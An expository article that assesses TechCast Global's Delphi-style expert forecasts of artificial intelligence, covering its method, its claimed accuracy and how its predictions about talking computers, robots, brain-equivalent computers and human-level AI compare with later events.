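# TechCast Global's forecasts of artificial intelligence and intelligent machines

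## How TechCast makes its forecasts and how accurate it says they are

TechCast is a forecasting project that pools experts' estimates of when new technologies will come into general use. William Halal, a former aerospace engineer who taught management and technology at George Washington University, began it in the early 1990s under the name GW Forecast. Artificial intelligence was one of many subjects it covered. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* (Halal, Kull and Leffmann, 1999) covered 85 technologies, in fields ranging from farming to space, and compared four rounds of the project's expert survey over eight years. TechCast gave years for its AI forecasts, and several of those years have passed, so some of them can now be checked.

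The online system dates from 1998, according to the US National Academies of Sciences. By 2006 Halal was running it both at George Washington University and through a company, TechCast LLC. By 2016 the company was called TechCast Global, Inc. ManufacturingTomorrow's press release *New TechCast AI Study Forecasts 20 Percent Job Loss by 2030* (2016) described it as a corporation that had evolved from academic studies at the university.

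### From a briefing to a pooled date

The surveys use the Delphi method, one of the oldest techniques in technology forecasting, a field that began with work at the RAND Corporation just after the Second World War. An organiser asks a panel of experts for estimates, shows them the pooled results and asks again, so that they can reconsider their answers. Halal added a briefing that the experts read before they answer, and called this an improved Delphi method in *Forecasting the technology revolution* (Halal, 2007).

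TechCast staff first choose a technology and scan journals, the press, the internet and conferences for facts about it. In 2016 nine editors did this work. They write a short analysis of how widely people already use it, how large its market might grow, what other forecasters expect, and which trends help or hinder it. To keep the analysis balanced, they deliberately include obstacles such as high costs and political or social resistance, according to *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030* (Halal, Kolber and Davies, 2016).

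The staff also define the event that the experts are to date. Usually this is the 30% adoption level, the point at which a technology has reached 30% of its potential use. Halal (2006) explained in *Technology's Promise* that they use this level because emerging technologies usually enter the mainstream at about that point. The total against which the 30% is measured varies by item. For alternative energy in the 2006 forecasts it was the world's energy use, for hypersonic planes it was long flights, and for automated roads it was highway traffic. Some items had no percentage. For space tourism, the event was the first passenger craft to fly 50 to 100 miles up, which is easy to recognise. A forecast that AI will take over 30% of routine knowledge work is much harder to check, because somebody has to decide which work is routine and then measure AI's share of it.

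Each expert reads the analysis online and enters a predicted year, their confidence in that year and an estimate of the eventual market. Experts concentrate on the technologies they know best and can skip the others. Software pools the answers into a "most likely year". In 2006, the panel expected quantum computers to be on sale by about 2021, plus or minus five years. For wild cards, which are events with large effects that may never happen, the panel gives a probability instead of a year. In May 2016 it gave a global pandemic a 16% chance.

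The experts then see the results and the process repeats every year or so, as Halal described it in 2006. Each new answer on the website updates the forecast automatically, so the online version works more like a continuous poll than a classic Delphi study, which has separate rounds.

In 2006, Halal said the panel had 100 experts. *TechCast's Top Ten Forecasts* (Davies and Halal, 2016) gave the number as 130, and the jobs paper of December 2016 gave it as 150. Fewer people contribute to any single forecast. Halal wrote in 2006 of about 50 or more sets of answers, and pointed out that forecasters consider a Delphi study reliable with a dozen experts. Some panellists were invited and others volunteered. Halal, Kolber and Davies conceded that not all were world-renowned, but considered them leading thinkers in their fields.

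### Panel estimates, background data and Halal's own views

TechCast's publications mix panel estimates, background data and Halal's own views. The panel estimates are figures that TechCast produced by pooling its experts' answers. The background data are facts and other people's forecasts that the staff collected for the experts to read. Halal gives his views in scenarios and opinion pieces that draw on the panel's dates but go well beyond them.

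Background data and panel forecasts can appear close together in TechCast's material. One slide in Halal (2016), *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, lists background data on AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation that a $1,000 computer would have the power of the brain by 2020 and a line that puts general AI (AI comparable to humans) at around 2040. Below the list is the TechCast forecast that weak AI (AI that does particular tasks) would replace routine knowledge work around 2025, give or take six years. Only the 2025 date on that slide is a panel estimate, so it would be a mistake to cite the 2040 date as a TechCast forecast.

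The 2006 article has a similar problem. Halal followed the panel's dates with his own scenarios for each decade, including one for 2020 in which AI permeates daily surroundings. The jobs paper separates survey results from other material more clearly. It states that the employment percentages in its background section are not survey results, and Halal signs an optimistic essay while Kolber and Davies sign a pessimistic one. Each forecast below carries one of the three labels.

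The separation is incomplete even in the jobs paper. The background data that the experts read before answering included two earlier TechCast forecasts, one on the automation of knowledge work and one on unemployment. Old panel estimates were therefore part of the evidence for new ones, which affects how much weight the experts' agreement deserves.

### The three-year margin

In 2006 Halal cited 15 years of surveys as evidence of TechCast's accuracy. Forecasts had varied by about three years on average, although the panel's members and the technologies' prospects had changed over that time. TechCast had also recorded the "arrivals" of several technologies roughly within three years of the forecast date. TechCast added in *The Future of the Future*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, that the standard deviations averaged 4.3 years, and it described its results as replicable to within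 three years.

The forecasts can fairly be called replicable, but a replicable forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose a panel predicts when a technology will arrive four times, in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2006, and its answers are 2010, 2011, 2009 and 2010. No answer is more than a year from the average, but if the technology arrives in 2022, they are all wrong by 11 to 13 years. The rounds agree because the experts share a mistaken assumption, and further rounds will not expose it.

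A Delphi survey makes this sort of agreement more likely because the experts see the earlier result before they answer again. TechCast's experts also read a common briefing, which has the same effect. Halal thought the stability especially compelling because the panel had changed. The change helps a little, since a few stubborn people are less likely to have produced the same number each time, but new members could see the old date too. The three-year figure is also looser than it sounds. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.3 years, only about half of the forecasts fall within three years of the average.

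The arrivals are better evidence, because they compare a date with an event, but a count of arrivals leaves out the worst misses. Suppose five hypothetical technologies were all forecast for 2010 and are checked in 2012. Three have arrived, in 2009, 2011 and 2012, with an average error of 1.3 years. The other two are not counted because they have not arrived yet. They arrive in 2018 and 2025, which brings the average error for all five to 5.4 years. The distortion is greatest when most of the forecast dates are recent or still to come, as TechCast's were in 2006.

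In the 2006 list, the panel expected hypersonic planes to make 30% of long flights by 2020, and TechCast put a Moon base and a human landing on Mars at about 2025. None of this had happened by December 2026, so a count of only the technologies that have arrived would omit all three. Other researchers have scored whole lists. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists rated all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century, and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, later set out to verify at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead.

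By 2016 TechCast was making a stronger claim. Halal's slides gave an average error of +1/-3 years, and the jobs paper gave the same range "at 10 years out". The figure seems to compare forecasts with outcomes, and would be an impressive result if it does. But neither source gave the number of forecasts behind it or a rule for technologies that had not yet arrived. It is also unclear whether -3 means that technologies arrived up to three years early or up to three years late.

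The jobs paper cites Halal (2013), *Forecasting the Technology Revolution*, an article in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, as the source of the band. According to its abstract, the article presents the project's latest results, "macro-forecasts" of economic and social change, examples of how organisations plan for new technology, and an analysis of forecasting as a way to reduce uncertainty. The abstract does not mention a validation study or AI. In 2013, any such study could have checked forecasts ten years after they were made only if they dated from 2003 or earlier.

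Without a list of the technologies TechCast scored, the +1/-3 band is poor evidence of how accurate its AI forecasts are. Those forecasts appear to be less certain than the band implies, since the slides give the 2025 date for routine knowledge work, then nine years away, a margin of six years either way.

### What "uncertainty" measures

Halal also claimed that the process reduces uncertainty to about 20–30% of its starting level. The slides show the status quo as 100% uncertainty, followed by two stages that each reduce it by 30–40%, leaving about 30%. This result is possible only if both decreases are percentages of the starting level. If the second decrease applied to the uncertainty left after the first, 36–49% would remain.

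A bigger difficulty is that the percentage isn't based on a defined measure of uncertainty. One possible measure is the range of years within which an expert is 90% sure an event will fall. If that range shrank from 40 years to ten, uncertainty would have dropped to 25% of its original level. To measure this, TechCast would have had to ask its experts for a range before they read the briefing and again at the end, and Halal describes no such comparison. The figure came "through experience", and Halal supported it by quoting a participant who thought the results were good enough to give decision makers a roughly correct estimate. The figure is probably best read as an informal judgement of how useful the process is. Even a properly measured fall in uncertainty would show only that the experts had become more confident, not that their dates were more accurate.

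### Expert judgment and the outside assessment

Halal anticipated the objection that expert judgment is subjective while quantitative forecasts are precise, and replied that quantitative methods also contain large uncertainties because they depend on assumptions. Halal considered TechCast's approach superior because it includes quantitative forecasts in the briefing and leaves the experts to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Halal also expected the experts' biases to balance out in the pooled result.

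The point about assumptions is good, since a trend line is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend will continue. The point about biases is weaker, because biases cancel only when they run in opposite directions, and people who volunteer to forecast new technologies may well share the same ones.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared past forecasts by method and found the quantitative ones more accurate. Expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that actually happened. The paper concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This is unfavourable to TechCast, whose main product is a predicted year, although the study did not directly test a system in which experts have quantitative forecasts in front of them. Two other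 findings are more favourable. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, for reasons the data did not explain. Forecasts in general were as likely to be too late as too early, which counts against the suspicion that forecasters always lean towards optimism.

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, examined TechCast for two US defence offices that wanted better warning of disruptive technologies. According to the National Academies' *Evaluating Existing Persistent Forecasting Systems*, the council's committee picked three systems that covered several fields, consulted several experts and gave the committee access to their staff. It included X2 because the sponsor had asked for it, and chose TechCast and the British government's Delta Scan because they allowed it to compare different approaches. Halal later wrote that the academies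 had cited TechCast as one of the three best systems in the world, but the committee did not rank the three against other systems.

The committee then compared each system with an ideal one. It rated TechCast as "partially" meeting five of the six characteristics and "limited" on the sixth, its tools for processing data. Neither of the other two systems met every requirement. The committee liked TechCast's simplicity, its constant updating, its clear numerical output and the fact that about half of its contributors were from outside the United States. It objected that the administrators chose the topics and did not disclose how they screened and analysed them, that the criteria for joining the panel were unclear, and that the system's operator turned everything into a single view of the future. It could also see no procedure for countering bias.

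The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also cites research suggesting that experts do not necessarily forecast better than a crowd, and it recommends using both. Accuracy was not among its six characteristics, so its verdict on TechCast covers the system's design, not whether the forecast dates were right. The committee wanted forecasting systems to keep their old predictions so that people could compare them with events. Halal's articles, published from 2000 on, provide such a record of TechCast's early AI forecasts.

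## Talking computers by 2010: the forecasts of 2000 to 2004

In the July–August 2000 issue of The Futurist, a magazine of forecasts, Halal listed the ten technologies that TechCast's research team considered most important for the coming decade. Three of them relied on AI. Virtual assistants would learn people's routines and do their daily tasks. "TeleLiving" would let people use computers for everything from shopping to work. Smart mobile robots would fit more AI into small machines. The other seven ranged from wireless portable computers to fuel-cell cars and genetically modified organisms. The team chose the ten because it thought they were likely to affect the economy and society, and because it was confident that the breakthroughs would come.

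Being on the list did not tie a technology to a particular date. Alternative energy was one of the ten, yet TechCast did not expect it to be widely used until 2016, according to FleetOwner's *All in a day's work*, an account of the results for trucking companies. TechCast did give a date for one kind of AI, expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It expected managers and engineers to use them routinely by 2012, two years later than it had predicted in 1998. It is hard to say whether they did, since TechCast set no threshold for "routinely".

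In 1998 TechCast forecast e-commerce for about 2018. Two years later it expected Americans to buy half of all goods electronically by 2004. The date had moved by 14 years, whereas Halal later cited an average shift of about three years as evidence of accuracy. The new date was also much too early. Halal's own figures for 2003 put adoption of online retailing at only 10%.

### The case for an intelligent interface

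Halal addressed AI directly in two short articles for the journal On the Horizon. In the abstract of *Artificial intelligence is almost here*, Halal (2003) conceded that the field had not been very successful, but argued that AI "may finally arrive in the next few years". He wrote that parts of it were emerging and that developers were already building them into information systems. The abstract does not define "arrive", so almost any outcome could count as a success or a failure. In the companion article, *E‐commerce forecasts*, Halal (2003) gave a firmer date, expecting the internet to become "conversational" in about 2010 and to enter the mainstream of advanced societies.

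A year later, Halal made the full argument in *The Intelligent Internet*, an article in The Futurist. Five technologies were improving at the same time: speech recognition, AI, computer chips, virtual environments and flat wall screens. Halal expected them to combine into an intelligent interface, a computer that people operate by ordinary conversation, and expected strong demand for it because 90% of Americans found computers too complex and time-consuming. Broadband was also spreading and needed new uses. Halal did not see the dot-com crash as a reason for doubt, since railways, telephones and radio had gone through a speculative boom and bust before they grew into large industries.

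The article contains four dated claims about AI:

- Reliable speech recognition would be common by 2010.
- Smart computers would learn and adapt within a decade, or by about 2014.
- Virtual robots, or animated characters that talk with users, would populate the web by 2010.
- A modest version of the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* would be available by about 2010.

Halal pictured daily life in 2010 with the PC out of sight in a corner and people talking to life-sized virtual persons on a wall screen while they shopped, worked, learned or consulted a doctor.

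### Where the 2010 date came from

TechCast's panel made none of these four forecasts. The panel for this study had 38 experts, an average of 22 of whom answered each question, and they estimated dates for 20 e-commerce applications. Halal's article names all 20, from broadband and online finance to remote surgery, and the list does not include speech recognition, AI or conversational computers. The AI claims came from background data, which Halal called "technology scanning", and from his own reading of the trends.

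Virtual reality was the closest item on the panel's list to an AI interface. The experts placed it among the more complex applications that would follow the first wave of 2004 to 2010. Halal nevertheless expected virtual environments all over the web by 2010. Both forecasts could be right, because virtual environments can exist online long before 30% of potential users adopt them, but the panel's forecast gave his scenario little support.

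A reader could easily have missed the distinction. In the abstract of the companion article, Halal presented the conversational internet as a result of the e-commerce forecast. Route Fifty's *The 'Intelligent Internet' is making gains*, a news report on the 2004 study, attributed the advances in speech recognition and AI to "new projections from TechCast". Halal's introduction also summarized the e-commerce results imprecisely, with all 20 applications reaching 30% adoption in the second half of the decade. The details further down have ten reaching that level by 2010 and the rest following over as much as two decades.

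The scanned evidence also varied in quality. Some of it described working products, such as the General Motors OnStar system, which relied mainly on voice commands and had two million subscribers. Much of it described plans. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was going to demonstrate a machine that answered questions in casual English, and the US Department of Energy was building a computer that could infer what its user intended. Halal supported the claim about virtual robots by quoting the chief executive of Native Minds, which sold them.

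Halal conceded that cynicism about AI's broken promises persisted, that some of the projects might fail, and that users might end up shouting at a virtual robot that kept misunderstanding them. But he considered the main obstacle to be a lack of vision among industry leaders, customers and the public after the dot-com crash. This was probably the weakest part of the argument. Enthusiasm and investment could overcome a lack of vision within a few years, but there was no particular reason to expect talking computers by 2010 if nobody yet knew how to make a computer follow a conversation.

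### The four claims against events

Speech recognition was already common for narrow tasks when Halal wrote. Amtrak's telephone agent, Julie, sold train tickets, a Lexus navigation system responded to over 100 commands, and Sprint offered voice dialling on most of its phones. Such systems worked because they only had to recognise a limited set of words. PBS's *what lies ahead?* gives train bookings and directory assistance as examples of speech recognition with "highly restricted vocabularies" and unnatural pauses between words.

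Researchers measure accuracy on unrestricted speech by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Halal reported that Microsoft was expected to match human accuracy within the next decade. Microsoft announced that result in October 2016, with an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. The announcement came roughly two years late, which is a good result for a forecast of this kind. Speech in noisy rooms or unfamiliar accents is harder to recognize than those recordings. If "reliable" means human accuracy, 2010 was at least six years too early.

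The claim about computers that learn and adapt came true by 2014, but it was easy to meet. Spam filters were already learning from examples in 2004, and by 2014 phones were recognising speech with neural networks, which also learn from examples. Halal also had more ambitious machines in mind, including one from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that would assess its own performance and change itself accordingly, but ordinary users had nothing like that in 2014.

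Virtual robots did not populate the web by 2010. One of Halal's examples was the website There, which had a three-dimensional world full of animated characters. It closed in March 2010 but later reopened.

The forecast of a talking computer is harder to judge because of the word "modest". Apple released Siri, an assistant that answers spoken requests, on the iPhone in October 2011. If Siri counts, Halal's forecast was off by about a year, within TechCast's three-year margin. *Forecasts and Strategy for a Changing World* (Halal, 2016) lists Siri among examples of "intelligent systems". Amazon followed in November 2014 with the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker.

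Siri seems too limited to fulfill the forecast, though. The computer in the film follows long conversations, and Halal predicted in his article that people would "converse naturally and comfortably" with machines. The early voice assistants handled short requests such as setting a timer, and often caused the frustration he had warned about. An analyst at Counterpoint Research made a similar forecast in June 2003, imagining software agents that would act as a true digital assistant by 2008. Twenty years later, the analyst judged that such agents still did not exist, despite Siri and Google Assistant.

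By then there was a better candidate, ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as CTV News recounts. People could hold long conversations with it on almost any subject, but at first only by typing. OpenAI added spoken conversation in September 2023. In 2024 it added a faster version that users could interrupt. On this stricter reading, the talking computer arrived 13 or 14 years late.

The virtual assistants on the 2000 list took longer still, because they had to do things as well as talk. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on assistants with their own computers in the cloud. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) gives the example of a user who phones a dot after work, asks it to revise a product launch plan, and finds the new plan ready the next morning. Subscribers to two paid plans got access first, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Dots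 are close to the assistant that TechCast described 26 years earlier, but the dot in the example follows an instruction rather than learning a routine.

### When conversational computers reached 30%

In the 2004 article, Halal applied the 30% adoption level to e-commerce but not to the intelligent interface. Applying it to the interface now gives very different dates, depending on which people are counted and what they have to do to qualify as adopters.

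OpenAI's user count has grown quickly. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) recorded the company's figures of 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. That is about 15% of the world's 8.3 billion people, or half of what the 30% level requires, and 20% of the roughly 6 billion people who are online.

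Shares are much higher in the United States. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported a June 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The figure depends on what counts as use. Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026) noted that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put the share who used chatbots for election information at 8%. Voice assistants had passed the threshold long before, as Pew found in 2017 that 46% of US adults used them.

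| What counts as use | Population | Share | Reached 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking to a voice assistant | US adults | 46% in 2017 | By 2017 |
| Using a chatbot | US adults | 33% in 2024, 49% in 2026 | By 2024 |
| Reading AI Overviews | US adults | 60% in 2026 | By 2026 |
| Using OpenAI's products weekly | People online | 20% in 2026 | Not yet |
| Using OpenAI's products weekly | Everyone | 15% in 2026 | Not yet |
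| Asking chatbots about the 2026 elections | US adults | 8% in 2026 | Not yet |

Chatbot use among US adults is probably the fairest test. Halal's 2003 abstract refers to "advanced societies", which suggests rich countries, and a chatbot can hold the kind of conversation he described. By that test, the intelligent interface entered the mainstream between late 2022 and 2024, at least 12 years after the forecast date. But the survey counts people who type as well as people who talk. The share who regularly hold spoken conversations with a chatbot would be lower, and might still be under 30%.

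For the world, the date depends on how fast use grows. OpenAI gained about 400 million weekly users between October 2025 and September 2026, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same products. It would reach 30% of the world's population in late 2029 if it kept adding that many users each year, or in mid-2028 if it kept growing by half each year. Including people who use only other companies' chatbots would make both dates earlier.

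Another complication is that the 30% level is a share of potential use, not of people. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts in Pew's 49%, but still does nearly everything else on a computer by touch or keyboard. If the intelligent interface had to handle 30% of what people do with computers, it would arrive much later than the survey figures suggest.

### The interface, the route and the date

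Halal was right about the most important feature of the interface. People now get information, advice and help with work by asking for it in ordinary language, and they use the same program for all three. He also saw why this would appeal to people who found computers too complicated.

He was mostly wrong about the hardware. Large flat screens became cheap and common, as he expected, but instead of using them to talk with life-sized virtual persons, people used their phones. TechCast's 2000 list had already included portable wireless computers, which were the more suitable device.

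Talking computers also arrived by a different technical route from the one Halal forecast. In 2004 he expected better speech recognition, 64-bit chips and a range of AI projects to combine into a conversational machine. Some of that research paid off, including a DARPA-funded project at the research institute SRI International that led to Siri. But to hold a conversation, a computer has to turn sound into words, work out what the words mean in context and compose a sensible reply. Halal's evidence was strongest for the first step, which is not enough on its own. Microsoft's speech recognition system matched human transcribers in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

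Language models, which supplied the other two steps, are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next word in very large amounts of text and then to give helpful answers. The 2004 article does not mention neural networks, but by 2016 Halal had added deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to TechCast's background data on AI.

Halal's timing was conventional. In 1994 the writer Bill Eager expected people to be talking to personal computers, bank machines and cars within a decade, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions. A timeline from Foresight for Development predicted that 2006–2010 would bring chatbots that 95% of people could not tell from humans. There was already reason for caution, since HPCwire (2000) reported that AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had promised fluent spoken conversation by the end of the century. TechCast's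 scanning included other people's forecasts, so it was likely to repeat their shared error. In 2006 Halal included advances in speech recognition and intelligent agents in a scenario for 2020.

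## AI everywhere by 2020 and human-level AI around 2040: the forecasts of 2006 to 2016

Halal called that scenario "Breakthrough" in "Technology's Promise", his Futurist article summarising the panel's results for seven fields of technology. By about 2020, computing power would match the human brain and allow AI to "permeate our environment". Huge advances in telemedicine, online education and government services would follow.

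The scenario was Halal's own, but the panel had dated individual technologies, including smart robots and the intelligent interface. A chart in the article shows the intelligent interface but doesn't give its year. Halal remarked that the forecasts on the information technology chart stop at about 2020, so the panel must have expected conversational computers by about then. A date near 2020 would have been better than Halal's 2010, since chatbot use among US adults passed 30% between late 2022 and 2024.

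The article drew on drafts of a book of the same name, which Halal published in June 2008. In the book, he called the 2020 scenario "High-Tech Arrival". He kept to that date in later work. *Through the megacrisis* (Halal, 2013) listed AI among the advances likely to bring the world to a more sophisticated level of development about 2020, and Halal (2013) expected the global economy to reach an "advanced stage" the same year.

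Halal's forecast that AI would "permeate" daily life is hard to judge because he set no threshold. By 2020 people in rich countries used AI whenever they searched the web, translated a page or unlocked a phone with their face, so in a loose sense he was right. Telemedicine and online education also grew enormously that year, but this was because the COVID-19 pandemic closed clinics and schools, and mostly video calling replaced them. The forecasts for robots, roads and computing power are specific enough to test.

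### Smart robots and automated roads

The panel expected robots to enter the mainstream about 2020, "possibly earlier". Halal meant machines that could walk, climb stairs, speak with people and perform complex tasks. He reported that the Japanese and Koreans intended to start placing them in homes by 2010, and compared the likely effect to that of the web.

This forecast was badly wrong. Velazco observed in *The next generation of home robots will be more capable* that the domestic robots in electronics shops are mostly for tidying up. The commentator van Hooijdonk describes 1X's $20,000 NEO as the first humanoid home robot that customers could pre-order, with US deliveries expected in 2026. Van Hooijdonk considers home robots far from ready for unsupervised daily use, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that 10% of US households could own a humanoid by 2035. That would be a third of the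 30% level, 15 years after TechCast's date. Robot vacuum cleaners are much more common than humanoids, but they do not climb stairs or hold conversations.

TechCast estimated that 30% of highway traffic would use automated roadways by 2025, plus or minus five years. Cars with sensors and wireless links would travel in close convoys along specially equipped lanes. Halal cited computer models in which automation doubled or tripled a highway's capacity. Automating a mile of highway would cost less than $10,000, while building a new mile would cost $1 million to $100 million. Given those figures, the forecast looks quite reasonable.

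But governments did not build the lanes. An automated lane is of little use until many cars carry the equipment, and drivers have little reason to buy the equipment until the lanes exist. Companies put the automation in the car instead, which avoids that problem but is technically harder because the car has to deal with pedestrians, roadworks and human drivers that a dedicated lane would have kept out.

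The margin of error runs to 2030, so the forecast is still open, but it has almost no chance of coming true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts the number of vehicles that Waymo, the clear US leader in driverless cars, may operate in San Francisco at about 4,000. If each drove 100,000 miles a year, a lot even for a taxi, together they would cover 400 million miles, or roughly 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles that Americans drive annually. A fleet a hundred times larger would account for about 1%. Cars that steer themselves on highways while the driver watches are far more common, but they are closer to the "intelligent cars" that TechCast forecast separately.

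### The $1,000 brain

In 2006 Halal did not say how much a computer as powerful as the brain would cost. The 2016 slides give a price of $1,000 and attribute the claim to Ray Kurzweil. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed and open predictions about AI, dates the forecast to 1999, when Kurzweil expected such a machine by 2019.

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and an assumed 200 calculations a second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶. He reached the date by extending the exponential growth of computing. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he traced that growth back to the US census of 1890 and updated the curve to 2008.

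In September 2020, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card that cost $699, so a buyer with $1,000 had about $300 left for the rest of a basic computer. According to Nvidia's specifications, the card could perform about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and about four times as many on the 16-bit numbers that neural networks often use.

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reviewed the evidence. One of its methods, based on what neurons and their connections do, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain.

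| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations a second | Number of $1,000 computers needed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10¹³ | One third |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | About 33 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | About 330 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | About 3,300 |

By Kurzweil's own estimate, the forecast was about 330 times too high, or about 80 times too high with 16-bit numbers. It was right only if the brain's true figure is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

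The shortfall was already visible when Halal showed the slides. In May 2016 Nvidia launched the GTX 1080, a $599 graphics card that could do about 9 × 10¹² operations a second. To reach 10¹⁶ by 2020, the computing power available for $1,000 had to grow more than a thousandfold in four years, or double about every five months. Graphics cards' performance per dollar roughly tripled in that time.

A computer that matched the brain's processing speed would not have been intelligent for that reason alone. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in November 2011, and general AI did not follow. Operations per second measure how fast a machine runs a program, and someone still has to find the right program. Carlsmith attached this condition to his estimates and warned that the software might be very hard to create.

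Developers find a neural network's program by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was well short of general AI. The $1,000 computer would have needed over 300 years to do the same work at full speed. Memory was another obstacle. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while the RTX 3080 had 10 gigabytes.

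### The source of the 2040 date

In the 2006 article, Halal described a peaceful and largely unified world in his scenario for 2040–2050 and did not mention human-level AI there. In May 2016, he presented slides at a symposium on military command and communications that included the line "General AI comparable to humans ~ 2040" in the background data. The line is not attributed to a forecaster.

Cooper covered the talk for SIGNAL magazine in *Future May Depend on Learning to Develop a Global Conscience* and reported both the 2040 date and the $1,000 brain as Halal's predictions, without mentioning Kurzweil. This is fair to Halal, who seems to have presented both without disagreeing, and it is reasonable to say that he expected general AI by 2040.

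The date probably came from surveys of the time. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to AIMultiple, the experts thought general AI would probably arrive between 2040 and 2050, and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. TechCast's date is at the early end of the 2040 to 2050 range.

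TechCast's background data included other dates. In the jobs paper of December 2016, Halal and colleagues quoted Ben Goertzel, leader of the open-source AI project OpenCog, who was "confident" of human-level AI by 2025. They also reported Kurzweil's view that powerful AI would soon follow the $1,000 brain. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, so the slides combined his hardware forecast with a much later one for AI. Goertzel's date has passed. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he called a breakthrough to human-level AI in 2026 "possible, not probable".

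Halal's recent forecasts are about "Global Consciousness," by which he means a widespread understanding of the world as one fragile system. In a January 2026 essay, Halal (2026) reported that TechCast's experts gave it a 65% probability of emerging about 2033. The publisher's description of his August 2026 book, *One World?* (Halal, 2026), repeats the forecast with a margin of five years. In the essay, Halal describes AI as the force that automates knowledge work and turns people's attention to values and beliefs, but he does not say when it will equal humans.

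### A 51% chance of the Singularity

The panel gave a related wild card in the 2016 slides, "Singularity Arrives", a probability of 51%. Among the wild cards, it rated only energy weapons more likely, at 58%. "Singularity" usually refers to a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or follow the changes, but some writers use it for the arrival of AI that surpasses humans.

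The slides give neither a definition nor a deadline, and without them the 51% figure means very little. It would be a radical forecast for 2030 but a fairly cautious one for 2100. An expert who expected a self-improving superintelligence could have given the same answer as one who expected very good software.

The panel's estimate of the Singularity's effects is also odd. Elsewhere in the slides, TechCast rates social impact from −10 to +10, and the Singularity scored +2, the same as human cloning and below legal marijuana at +3. The experts may have imagined a mild event, or they may have disagreed sharply. If half had answered +9 and half −5, the mean would also be +2. TechCast would need to publish the individual answers to show which it was.

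### 2040 beside other forecasts

Forecasts of general AI made since 2016 disagree widely, partly because the forecasters were dating different events.

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The researchers answered in 2023, though the journal version came out in October 2025. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart, which is a good reason not to take any single date from such a survey too seriously.

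*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, reports more recent views. Its demanding test required a commercial AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% chance overall by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

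Others are much bolder. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

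| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012–13 | AI does most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Goertzel | 2013 | Human-level AI | 2025 |
| TechCast's background data | 2016 | General AI comparable to humans | About 2040 |
| AI researchers reported by PYMNTS | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
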